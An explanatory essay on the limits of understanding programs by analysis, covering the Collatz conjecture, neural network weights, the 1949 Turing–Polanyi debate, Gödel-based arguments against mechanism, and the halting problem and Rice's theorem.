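# How far complex programs can be understood by analysis, and what this means for machine understanding

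## What it means to understand a program

A computer program is a finite set of instructions or numbers that determines what a computer does with each input. People write most programs by hand, but others, including the ones behind chatbots, come from automatic training. An engineer may need to know what a program will do before an aircraft flies on it, and a philosopher may need to know in order to say whether the machine running it thinks. People have disputed how far analysis can supply this knowledge since the first electronic computers. In October 1949, the mathematician Alan Turing told a seminar that the program inside even a simple machine could be impossible to find.

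### Programs, and three ways to learn about them

Here is a complete program. It takes a year as input. If the year divides evenly by 4, it outputs "leap year"; otherwise it outputs "ordinary year".

A specification is a separate statement of what a program is supposed to do. For a program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year, the specification might be to say whether a given year has a 29 February in the Gregorian calendar. The program fails to meet this specification because it calls 1900 a leap year, while the calendar drops the leap day in years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400. Nothing in the program taken alone is a mistake. If a shop needed answers only for 1901 to 2099, it could adopt a narrower specification, and the same program would be correct. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists specification,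 programming, verification and testing as distinct problems.

Testing the leap-year program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification, which requires no access to the code. A tester who started at 1901 and went year by year would see 199 correct answers before the first wrong one, at 2100. Inspection means reading the program, and it reveals the fault immediately if the reader knows the calendar and notices that the program has no rule for century years. Formal analysis means using mathematical reasoning to derive facts about all runs. It gives the most exact result, which is that the program and the calendar disagree in exactly three years in every 400.

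Most programs also store information as they run, so the same input can produce different responses at different times. A cash machine, for example, may count wrong PINs and keep the customer's card after the third. Programmers call the contents of memory at a given moment the internal state. A tester who stops after two wrong PINs won't see the machine keep the card, but someone who inspects the program can find the count, either by reading the code or by watching the memory while the program runs.

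### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Understanding a program can mean being able to predict its output, state what it computes, explain how it does so, or guarantee that it never does some given thing. A competent reader can do all four for a program as small as the leap-year rule, which is probably why people switch between these meanings without noticing. As programs grow, a reader may soon be able to do some of these things but not others.

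Suppose a woman owns two identical, deterministic chess computers. She can always predict the first one's move correctly by entering the same position into the second. But she may not know the rules of chess. In that case she cannot say what the machine computes, let alone how, and she cannot guarantee anything about positions she has not tried.

Suppose a program breaks a whole number into its prime factors. A schoolchild can state exactly what it computes, but cannot predict its output for a 60-digit number and has no idea what method it uses. Knowing what the program computes also does not rule out harmful behavior. It could return the correct factors and also send a copy of every number to a stranger.

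An engineer can sometimes guarantee something about a program's behaviour without understanding most of the program. A hospital pump, for example, might run a program of a hundred thousand lines whose last line reduces any dose above 5 millilitres to 5. If she checks that every dose passes through that line before it reaches the motor, and that nothing alters it afterwards, she can guarantee that the pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres at a time. But if she doesn't understand the other lines, she can't say what dose a patient will get, or why.

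That leaves explanation without the rest. The best example is a famous one.

### The Collatz loop

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. Stop on reaching 1, and otherwise apply the rule again to the new number. Programmers call such a repeated passage a loop. Starting from 7, the loop produces

7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1

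and stops after 16 steps, having climbed as high as 52. A start of 27 takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232. The Collatz conjecture, which bears the name of the German mathematician Lothar Collatz, holds that the loop stops for every start. Nobody has proved it. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n < 2^N*, judges a proof to be out of reach with current techniques, and Evans (2026), in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*, a newspaper column of November 2026, opens with the mathematician Paul Erdős's remark that mathematics may not be ready for such problems.

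Angeltveit reports that Barina has tested the Collatz conjecture for every start below 2<sup>71</sup>, a record that covers more than two thousand billion billion numbers. Elsenhans (2025), in *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers*, describes a method by which a standard PC can check far larger single starts, random numbers of up to ten billion digits. But there are infinitely many starts. Thompson (2011), in *An Alternative Computational Approach to the 3n + 1 Conjecture*, points out that checking them one after another can never prove the conjecture, even if it is true. It can only disprove the conjecture or add some confidence.

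Even running the program on a counterexample might not disprove the claim. If the starting number led into another cycle, an observer could detect it because a number would repeat. But if the numbers kept growing forever, the observer would only ever see a run that had not finished yet.

Formal analysis shows that every start above 1 that is even or leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 soon drops below its own value. These starts make up three quarters of all numbers. An even start drops below itself in one step. An odd start that leaves remainder 1 has the form 4*k* + 1. Tripling it and adding one gives 12*k* + 4, and two halvings bring that to 3*k* + 1, which is less than 4*k* + 1 whenever *k* is at least 1. This does not prove that these starts reach 1, but it does show that the smallest start that fails, if there is one, must leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Elsenhans notes that only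 those numbers need checking.

The number 7 is one of them, and it suggests why the algebra cannot simply continue. If each odd step also includes the halving that must follow it, 7 goes to 11, then 17, then 26. Here 7 is 2<sup>3</sup> − 1 and 26 is 3<sup>3</sup> − 1. For any *k*, 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 rises for *k* steps in a row to reach 3<sup>*k*</sup> − 1, so no fixed number of steps is enough to bring every starting number below its initial value. Mathematicians expect the conjecture to hold largely because of averages. An odd step multiplies the number by about 3/2, an even step halves it, and an equal mix of the two shrinks it in the long run. But that reasoning treats the steps as random, when each one is determined by the current number.

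A failed refutation from the summer of 2026 shows that formal results also need care. *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (IT之家, 2026), a news story from a Chinese technology site, reports that the verification specialist Ramana Kumar published what he took to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, had accepted it. The proof claimed that some number never reaches 1 but did not identify one. Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept a plain falsehood, so the conjecture remained unresolved. The cause was a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check of whether a proof is valid, and Lean's developers repaired it.

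The Collatz loop can be understood in only some of the four senses. Anyone who can halve and triple can explain every step of how it works. Its result for a given start can be predicted, but in general only by running the loop, and so only if the run ends. Nobody has proved that it always stops. Without that proof, nobody can fully state what the loop computes either, because "it answers 1 for every start" may or may not be true. No single procedure can determine for every program whether it stops, a limit that later theorems make precise, but Collatz is one program, and somebody may yet find a proof for it. The difficulty does not come from the program's length, since it fits in a sentence.

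### Written programs and trained networks

Length is still a difficulty of its own, and the largest programs now are ones that nobody wrote line by line.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers, its weights. The network turns its input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through layers of small units. In a simple network, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and sends on the sum, often after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative sum with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, a unit sends on 0.4. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input while the weights stay the same. The weights usually start as random numbers and are then adjusted by training. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output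 is from the desired one, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. For a language model, the typical example is a stretch of text, and the desired output is the word or part of a word that comes next. After a very large number of repetitions, the network may do its task well, although no person has chosen any of its weights.

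In principle, all three routes remain open for a neural network. A user can test it, anyone who holds the weights can read them and record the activations, and a mathematician can reason about the arithmetic, which is elementary. However, the specification is usually missing or partial. A leap-year program can be checked against the rules of the calendar, but nobody has written down the right reply to every message that a chatbot might receive.

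The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a large program whose code anyone can read. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk) reports that a development version measured on 30 June 2026 had 43,179,595 lines across all files, of which about 32.4 million were code. Most of the growth comes from drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware. *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* (Leemhuis) notes that the total had more than doubled in just under ten years. A person who read one line of code a second for eight hours every day, without pausing to think, would need about three years to read all the code.

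Kimi K3 is a convenient large network for comparison because its weights are public. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives it 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, weights) and calls it the first open model to reach that size. The network contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each piece of text, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). At one weight a second, the reader who finished Linux in three years would need about 266,000 years to read K3.

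Comparing lines with weights understates the relative size of Linux, because a line holds much more information than a weight. Storage is a fairer measure. Moonshot AI describes a format that uses four bits per weight. If nearly all the weights use it, the network takes up about 1.4 terabytes, nearly 900 times the 1.6 gigabytes of the Linux source.

The difference in kind between code and weights probably matters more than either ratio. Linux contains about 4.85 million lines of comments, in which programmers tell one another what the code is for. Programmers also chose the names in the code and arranged its files by purpose. A weight has no comment or name. Its position shows which unit it feeds, and its value is the result of training. The history that might help to explain that value is often unavailable too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open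 releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. Anyone can download such a network and inspect every number in it, but will find very little that explains what the numbers are for.

### Understanding a machine, and a machine that understands

So far, "understanding" has meant people understanding programs, but the word is also used for what programs do. Moonshot AI claims in its announcement that K3's architecture "understands text, images, and video within the same model". This describes what the network can do with a picture or a paragraph, not whether anyone at the company can explain how the network does it.

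People's understanding of a machine and the machine's own understanding are different things, and neither implies the other. A heating engineer understands a thermostat completely, but few people would say that the thermostat understands warmth. A user may think a chatbot understood her question even though neither she nor its makers could trace how it produced the answer. Connecting the two kinds of understanding takes a further argument. One such argument is that a machine whose rules are fully known cannot really be thinking. Another is that a machine must contain the right kind of process, and not merely give the right replies, before it understands anything. Both arguments have had serious defenders. Turing's 1949 remark was about what people can find out about a machine, but he made it in a debate about whether machines can have minds.

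## Turing's dispute with Polanyi over programs that cannot be found out

The debate took place on 27 October 1949 in the philosophy seminar of the University of Manchester. Dorothy Emmet, a professor of philosophy, organised the meeting. Turing and Max Newman, the professor of pure mathematics, attended, as did two experts on the brain, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the zoologist J. Z. Young, who studied memory in the octopus. Turing's main opponent was Michael Polanyi, who had left chemistry for "social studies" a year earlier and believed he had a conclusive argument that no machine can represent a mind.

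An anonymous member of the philosophy department took the minutes, which fill five typed pages headed "Rough draft". Wolfe Mays, who attended, later passed on a copy. Jack Copeland published a transcript of it as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, with Turing and others as the named authors. Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, values the typescript as a record of what stimulated Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, edited another copy from Polanyi's files, together with the paper Polanyi wrote for the occasion.

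Turing's remark about finding a program comes from the minutes, which are not a verbatim record and are weak evidence of anyone's exact words. Several speakers appear only as a row of dots and a question mark. In one place Polanyi himself seems to equate the rules of logic with the rules that determine our behaviour. Blum suspects that the typist left out a name, because Polanyi was probably accusing Turing of equating them.

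### Polanyi's case against the machine

In *Can the mind be represented by a machine?*, dated 13 September 1949, Polanyi begins by treating a computing machine as a formal system in operation. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of inference so exact that applying them takes no insight. A machine can print whatever such a system can prove, and Polanyi assumes that a machine can do nothing more.

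He then turns to a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that amounts to "this formula has no proof in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts the formula. A consistent system, one that never contradicts itself, therefore cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true.

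A person who follows this reasoning accepts the formula and can add it to the axioms. The enlarged system has its own unprovable formula, which the person also accepts, and the process never ends. Polanyi called this process reflection, because the mind draws a new conclusion by examining its own reasoning. He held that no one can reduce the whole process to rules, and therefore that only a mind can carry it out.

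Polanyi drew a similar lesson from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown that a consistent formal language cannot contain a word "true" that applies to its own sentences. Such a word would allow the sentence "this sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Polanyi wrote that people can always ask whether what they have just said is true, and that their powers must therefore be wider than those of any formal language.

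Somebody else wrote objections on the typescript. Blum compared the handwriting with Turing's manuscripts and guesses that it could be Turing's. Where Polanyi claims that no one can formalise the process of discovery, the annotator wrote "not in the same language. But we can formalize the meta-language". A meta-language is a language for talking about another language. The annotator also objected to Polanyi's claim that our minds do not have the limits Tarski found, writing "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

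Both notes seem right. A second formal system that has the first one's consistency among its axioms can prove the first one's Gödel formula, so a machine could take any single step that Polanyi describes. And a person who applies "true" to every sentence, including "this sentence is not true", runs into the same contradiction as the formal language. Polanyi is still right that no single formal system takes all the steps, but he never showed that any human does either. Newman opened the seminar with much the same objection. He said that the new formulas follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them, and he thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

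In the rest of his paper, Polanyi relies less on mathematics and argues that applying a rule takes judgement. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the legal code strictly, but each time a body of interpretation grew up around it. Kant had given a general reason for this. Any rule for applying a rule must itself be applied, so at some point a person must simply judge. Kant thought that people can acquire judgement only by practice, not by being taught. Polanyi added that we cannot build into a machine what we cannot teach. He thought that scientists also rely on judgement whenever they accept one empirical conclusion and reject another, since no formal criterion separates the two.

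Polanyi concluded that either the brain works as a machine and its functions do not determine the mind, or its functions do determine the mind and the brain is not a machine. Before Turing spoke, then, Polanyi had already allowed that the brain might be a machine.

### "Quite a simple machine"

Before the exchange with Polanyi, the seminar had discussed how to investigate a machine. Young pointed out that a physiologist starts with a system he did not make, whereas people make a mechanical brain themselves. The physiologist can stimulate points and see what happens, and Young asked whether the "mechanicians" did the same. Newman suggested asking how someone could discover the design of a calculating machine, "approaching the thing from the outside as it were". An unnamed speaker replied that one could send impulses into the machine too. Turing had remarked early in the evening that one may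 "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason.

Emmet then proposed that the vital difference was consciousness. Turing answered with the example of a man doing an addition sum on a blackboard, who is conscious of the method he follows but not of the work his nerve cells are doing. Turing wanted to distinguish the method from the mechanism.

Polanyi took Turing to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the "semantic function", Polanyi's name for what a person does in taking symbols to mean something. Polanyi disagreed, saying that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. He used "specify" to mean giving a complete account of the rules a thing works by, which is not what programmers mean by a specification.

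Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. According to the minutes, he added that nobody could find the program put into even "quite a simple machine", and that we are in the same position with the brain. He concluded that this inability does not show that the mind is unspecifiable.

The two men exchanged a few more sentences. Then a speaker not named in the minutes returned to the undiscoverable program and asked whether Turing's point "could be clarified". The minutes record no answer, and the next entry is about memory.

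It was a good question, because "find" is ambiguous. An investigator might work out the program from outside, by feeding the machine inputs and studying its outputs, or might open the machine and look for the program. Looking inside seems easy on a digital computer, which stores its instructions as digits. An engineer who copied out those digits would in one sense have found the program, even if she had no idea what it was for. This makes it more likely that Turing meant finding the program from outside, as does Newman's earlier remark.

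But the comparison with the brain is less clear, because physiologists do open brains. Young had just told the seminar that an octopus normally remembers a simple trick for eight to ten days, but for only five or six minutes if a certain centre in its brain is cut out. If "the same position" covered that kind of work as well, Turing may have meant that an investigator can fail to work out even a machine that has been opened, but the minutes of the seminar do not show whether he did.

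### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

A year later, in his 1950 paper, Turing answers nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. The eighth, which he calls the argument from informality of behaviour, is close to Polanyi's argument about judges, but sharper. It starts from the claim that nobody can write rules that tell a man what to do in every possible situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may show both together. He may decide that stopping is safest, but this may cause further difficulty later. Turing agrees with this much. The argument goes on that a man with a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, but since there is no such set, men cannot be machines.

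As it stands, the inference is invalid. Anyone who lives in Paris lives in France, but someone who lives outside Paris may still live in France. Similarly, even if having complete rules would make a man a machine, a man without them might still be one.

Turing suspected that people find the argument persuasive because they confuse two kinds of regularity. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as "stop if you see red lights", that a person can know about and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a man's body, such as that he will squeak if you pinch him. The method on the blackboard and the nerve cells differ in the same way.

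Restating the objection in terms of laws of behaviour makes its logic valid. Turing accepts that any machine obeys such laws, so if men obeyed none, they could not be machines. But the objector must now show that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, and the traffic lights example does not show this. The only way to look for such laws is by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say that scientists had searched enough.

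He then offered an example to make the point "more forcibly". He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. Suppose that people who search for the laws of a system by observing it are sure to find those laws if they exist.
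2. Then they could learn enough about any machine that moves between definite states, as a digital computer does, to predict its behaviour within a reasonable time. Turing allows a thousand years.
3. The Manchester program has definite laws, since Turing put them there.
4. Nobody could learn enough from its replies to predict an untried one.
5. So people who search by observation are not sure to find the laws of a system, even when it has them. Their failure to find complete laws of human behaviour does not show that there are none.

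The example has to be a machine because the person who wrote its program knew there were laws to find. An observer who found no laws governing a natural object could always wonder whether there were any.

Turing's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody could predict an untried reply. He does not prove this, and he reports no trial in which anyone took up his challenge. The claim is also stronger than the one in the minutes, if they concern a search from outside. Someone who had found the program could run it to predict every reply, so if prediction is impossible, finding the program must be impossible too. But prediction may be possible even when the program cannot be found. For example, the owner of the two identical chess computers can use one to predict the other perfectly while knowing nothing about its program.

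How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks, before any search, that the chances are even that human behaviour has complete laws. If a search would find existing laws nine times in ten, its failure should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. If it would find them one time in a thousand, her estimate should stay almost exactly at a half. If Turing was right about his program, a search for its laws had almost no chance of success. The chance may be better with people, since friends and psychologists predict a good deal of human behaviour, and the program was probably far harder to predict than any person is. But the laws in question would have to be complete, and partial success at predicting people leaves plenty of room for complete laws that nobody has discovered.

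None of this shows that the mind is a machine, since we could fail to find its program whether or not it has one. Later in the paper, Turing admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He also grants that the nervous system is not a machine that moves between definite states, so the Manchester program is not even a small model of it. The program is only a counterexample to the inference that if we can't find a program, there isn't one.

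In the same paper, Turing proposed to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. He expected that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also imagined engineers who build a working machine by trial and error and cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates. The taught machine differs from the sixteen-figure program, which an observer cannot predict but its author fully understands. The teacher is free to look inside the machine and can partly predict it, but still does not understand it. If Turing had something like this in mind in 1949, opening the machine would not have been enough to understand it. But the minutes do not connect his remark about the program with learning.

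### Whether Turing changed the subject

In an article of 2000 that Blum quotes, Mays objects that Turing was identifying the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable and had made no such claim about the elements of the brain. Much earlier, in *Can Machines Think?*, his reply to Turing's 1950 paper, Mays had pointed out that Turing uses "adult mind" and "adult brain" interchangeably. Turing proposes there to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, and in the next sentence he expects education to produce "the adult brain". Mays believed in private psychological events that each person knows by introspection, so for him a complete account of the brain would not describe the mind.

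The objection accurately describes what Turing said, since in the minutes he moves from the mind to the brain and back within two sentences. But he was arguing only that "nobody can specify it" does not follow from "nobody has specified it", which is as true of minds as of brains. The switch would be a serious fault if he had been arguing that the mind is a machine, because he would then have assumed the main thing he needed to prove.

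The more damaging complaint against Turing's reply is that Polanyi did not rely, or did not mainly rely, on inferring impossibility from failed attempts. The story of the French and Swiss judges does make that inference, and Turing's reply works well against it. But the reply does not address the arguments from Gödel and Tarski, which are meant to show that no attempt could succeed. Those need a separate answer, of the kind that Newman and the notes in the margin gave.

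Kant's regress is another argument from principle, and the blackboard suggests how Turing might have answered it. A person who needed a rule for applying every rule could never begin. Turing explained in 1950 that a computer's control unit obeys instructions in the right order because engineers built it to, so it needs no further rule. If nerve cells work in a similar way, the regress ends in a mechanism that operates without consulting a rule. Polanyi could still say that a mechanism which merely operates has not judged anything, but the dispute would then be about what judgement is rather than whether a machine could perform it.

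At the seminar Polanyi gave a different rejoinder. He said that logical problems cannot be decided by empirical methods, and that any specification of the mind implies "unspecified and pro-tanto unspecifiable elements" (*pro tanto* means "to that extent"). The minutes are very compressed here, but a passage from his later book *Personal Knowledge*, which Blum quotes, helps explain the point. A formal system works as a system of proof only because somebody recognises its symbols, takes its axioms to assert something and accepts its proofs as proofs, and these acts are not part of the system. On this view, no discovery could fill the gap in our knowledge of the mind, which makes it unlike our ignorance of a machine's program.

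Suppose a neurologist writes a complete account of how her patient's brain works. She must understand the account to use it, and her own understanding is not in it. A colleague could then write an account of her brain, but he would rely on his own understanding to do so. Every specification leaves out the person using it, but it does not follow that some particular mind must be left out of every specification. The argument also applies to machines, which Polanyi had just said are fully specifiable, because a person has to understand a calculator's specification to use it.

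According to the minutes, Turing felt that this meant "my mind as I know it cannot be compared to a machine". He may have been conceding the point or trying to get Polanyi's view straight. Either way, the remark suggests that he had seen the difference between the mind as a person knows it from within and the brain as a physiologist studies it, even if his wording elsewhere ignores it. Polanyi answered that to accept someone as a person is to accept unspecified functions. This is a claim about how people treat one another and leaves open what a search might find.

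### Lucas's challenge

Ten years later, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave a stronger form of the Gödel argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which he read to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published in 1961. Lucas argues that any machine is a formal system in physical form. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true. But we can see that the formula is true, so Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

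An engineer could repair the machine by adding the missing formula, or a whole procedure for adding such formulas. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, with a different formula that it cannot prove. Turing had already objected that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time, never over all of them at once. Lucas thinks one at a time is enough. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who thinks minds are machines, moves first by proposing a model. The mechanist may choose any model, but it must be "one he can specify, and will stick to". Lucas then finds a formula that the model cannot prove.

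The argument's weakest point is consistency. To see that the machine's Gödel formula is true, one has to know that the machine is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel formula. Without that knowledge, anyone can establish only that the formula is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

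Lucas answers that people may fairly assert their own consistency. They contradict themselves, but they treat their contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would affirm anything. This may justify some confidence in people's consistency, but it does not show how a person could tell that a particular large machine is consistent, and a machine equal to a human mathematician would have a very large specification. The flaw in Lean's kernel, which let it accept a plain falsehood, is a reason for caution about such judgments.

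Lucas accepted that a machine might grow so complicated that nobody could predict it, even in principle, and that it might then begin to have a mind of its own. But he would no longer call it a machine, because by a machine he meant something whose operation we can understand from the operation of its parts. Turing's sixteen-figure program easily meets this definition, since anyone who had the instructions could work out every reply, even though it is hard to find the instructions from the replies alone. But if being open to analysis is part of what "machine" means, then "no mind is a machine" becomes partly a matter of definition, and it leaves open whether an engineer could build something with a mind out of valves and relays.

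### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, gives the most instructive reply to Lucas in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003, first published in 1967). He calls the machine Maud and asks exactly what Gödel's theorem prevents her from doing. She cannot prove her Gödel formula from her own axioms by her own rules, but neither can Lucas. He can perhaps prove it informally, but Benacerraf does not see that the theorem stops Maud from finding informal proofs as well. Lucas's answer is that Maud does everything, formal or informal, because of her program, so all of it together corresponds to some larger formal system, which has a Gödel formula too.

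Benacerraf's other point is harder to answer. To apply Gödel's method to a machine, one must have its program. Benacerraf sees no reason to think that he or Lucas could "determine its program by watching its output" if the machine were a black box they were not allowed to open. Turing had said the same of quite a simple machine, if he meant finding the program from outside. He used the difficulty to defend the possibility that the mind has a program, while Benacerraf uses it to challenge the claim that Gödel had ruled this out.

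He concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that some particular machine can prove everything I can, that I can prove this machine consistent, and that I can prove it adequate for arithmetic. Lucas gives up the first, but Gödel's theorem doesn't require him to give up that one rather than another. Lucas could instead keep it and admit that he can't prove the machine consistent. He may then be a machine whose program is so complex that he can't find out what it is.

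Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that this makes mechanism empty. If he asks the mechanist which machine he is, the only answer is that he is himself. Lucas thought mechanism can worry us only if somebody could in principle know his program and use it to predict and explain everything he does.

A claim can have content even if it does not identify its subject. A detective may know that one of twelve guests took a necklace without knowing which one. Similarly, a stranger at the Manchester computer could correctly have said that some program of at most 1,000 units was producing the replies, without being able to write a line of it. That claim would have ruled out a hidden person or a random process as their source.

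Lucas also made a more technical charge, that the mechanist holds that some machine is Lucas even though Lucas has an argument, for each machine in turn, that it is not. But each of those arguments needs the premise that the machine in question is consistent. If one of the machines really is Lucas, he will be unable to prove that machine's consistency, so his argument fails for the one machine it most needs to rule out. Lucas expected this objection and replied that the mechanist supplies the premise. Anyone who claims that a machine is equal to Lucas must admit that it is consistent, and Lucas can then assert the Gödel formula. This reply works in a debate, but the machine can already prove that the formula is true if the machine is consistent. Given the same admission as a new premise, it will reach the same conclusion.

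Benacerraf's argument rules out only proof. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains that if an idealised version of a person is a certain machine, that person cannot prove with mathematical certainty that he is that machine. He might still have very good inductive evidence that he is. Shapiro adds that Gödel himself made essentially this point. Turing raised a different obstacle, since he doubted that observers could find a program by studying what a machine does. Gödel's theorem would not prevent them from finding it. It would only prevent a person from turning such evidence about himself into a proof.

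Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, likewise thinks that the argument against mechanism fails but still supports a weaker conclusion, that if some computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, then in principle we cannot fully grasp how it works. He treats this as a limit on self-reflection. It applies only to a machine that matches all our mathematical reasoning, so it gives no reason to expect that analysis must fail for the program on the Manchester computer or any other that does less.

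## What theorems say about analysing programs

Gaifman's limit does not apply to ordinary programs, but older theorems do. Turing published the first in 1936, thirteen years before the Manchester seminar. In its modern form, it concerns whether a program will ever stop, which is about the simplest thing one can ask of a program.

### The halting problem

A program is text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. A halting tester would be a program that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input. No such tester can exist, and the proof takes four steps.

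1. Use the tester to write a new program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program P and runs the tester to learn whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the tester reports "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the tester reports "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
3. Now give Contrary its own text.
4. If the tester reports that Contrary stops on this input, Contrary loops forever. If it reports that Contrary runs forever, Contrary stops. The tester is wrong either way.

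The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

The proof defeats each tester with a particular program, but an engineer can sometimes work out what that program does. Suppose she knows that her tester never gives a wrong answer, though it sometimes runs forever without giving one. It cannot give an answer for Contrary running on its own text, because either answer would be wrong. The engineer therefore knows that Contrary will run forever without getting a result, although her tester cannot establish this. As with Lucas's machines and their Gödel formulas, she can add the missing answer to the tester, but the improved tester has a Contrary of its own. Her reasoning also depends on already knowing that the tester is never wrong.

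### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the result about stopping to nearly every property a specification might include. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and that is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it.

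Suppose a program called Calendar classifies every year correctly by the Gregorian calendar. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that takes a year, runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs Calendar on the year. The new program classifies every year correctly if P stops on x, though perhaps after a delay, and never answers if P doesn't stop. A procedure that could always tell whether a program classifies every year correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. If P is the Collatz loop, checking the new program means settling the Collatz conjecture for the starting number x.

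The same argument works for any other property that a permanently silent program lacks, with Calendar replaced by a program that has the property. A silent program does have some properties, such as never ordering a dose above 5 millilitres. For these, the argument works on the opposite property, because a procedure that decides one also decides the other.

The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines. It also does not cover whether the program stops within a million steps on a given input, which anyone can check by running it for that many steps.

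### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program. They do not make any particular program impossible to understand, and people have proved many facts about particular programs.

A weaker limit applies to single programs. For any formal system that proves only true statements about programs, there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever. Otherwise, a computer could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching the system's proofs for one showing that the program never stops. Another system may be able to prove that the program runs forever, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the program is one anyone wants to use.

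Programmers can also choose a language in which fewer questions are undecidable. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it begins, every program in the language stops. Some questions about all inputs are still undecidable. For example, a program in this language can take a number *n*, run some other program P for *n* steps, and output 1 if P has stopped and 0 if it has not. It outputs 0 for every *n* exactly when P never stops, so deciding whether it always outputs 0 would also decide whether P ever stops. Such questions are decidable in a language with no loops and only addition, multiplication by constants and comparison.

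The most common response is to keep the general language and accept an analyser that sometimes fails to settle the matter. Consider this program:

    x = 0
    while x < 100:
        x = x + 3
    output 1 / (x − 101)

The loop leaves x at 102, so the last line divides by 1 without error. At each point in the program, an interval analyser records only a lower and an upper bound on x, which lets it handle programs whose inputs are unknown.

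Before the loop, x is 0. One pass makes it 3, so the analyser widens the range at the loop's test to 0–3, and after another pass to 0–6. It could continue like this, but many analysers save time by provisionally removing the upper limit when it keeps rising. The test then restores a limit, because only values below 100 enter the loop. Inside the loop, x therefore lies between 0 and 99, and adding 3 gives 3–102, or 0–102 with the starting value included. Another round gives the same range, so the analyser has found an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the test. The program leaves the loop only when x is at least 100, so the final value lies between 100 and 102.

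That range includes 101, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because x is always a multiple of 3 and 101 is not. If the last line had divided by x − 103 instead, the same analysis would have proved the division safe. An analyser that also tracked remainders would drop the warning, but it would still raise false alarms on other programs.

An analyser is sound if it never passes a faulty program and complete if it passes every correct one. For the properties that Rice's theorem covers, no analyser that always finishes can be both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyser that reports "don't know" for every program is sound. A sound analyser's usefulness depends on how often it gives a definite answer for the programs people write, which can only be measured in practice.

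### Finite machines

A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking its halting problem is decidable. If *n* bits can change while the machine runs, it has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. So after 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps it has either stopped or never will.

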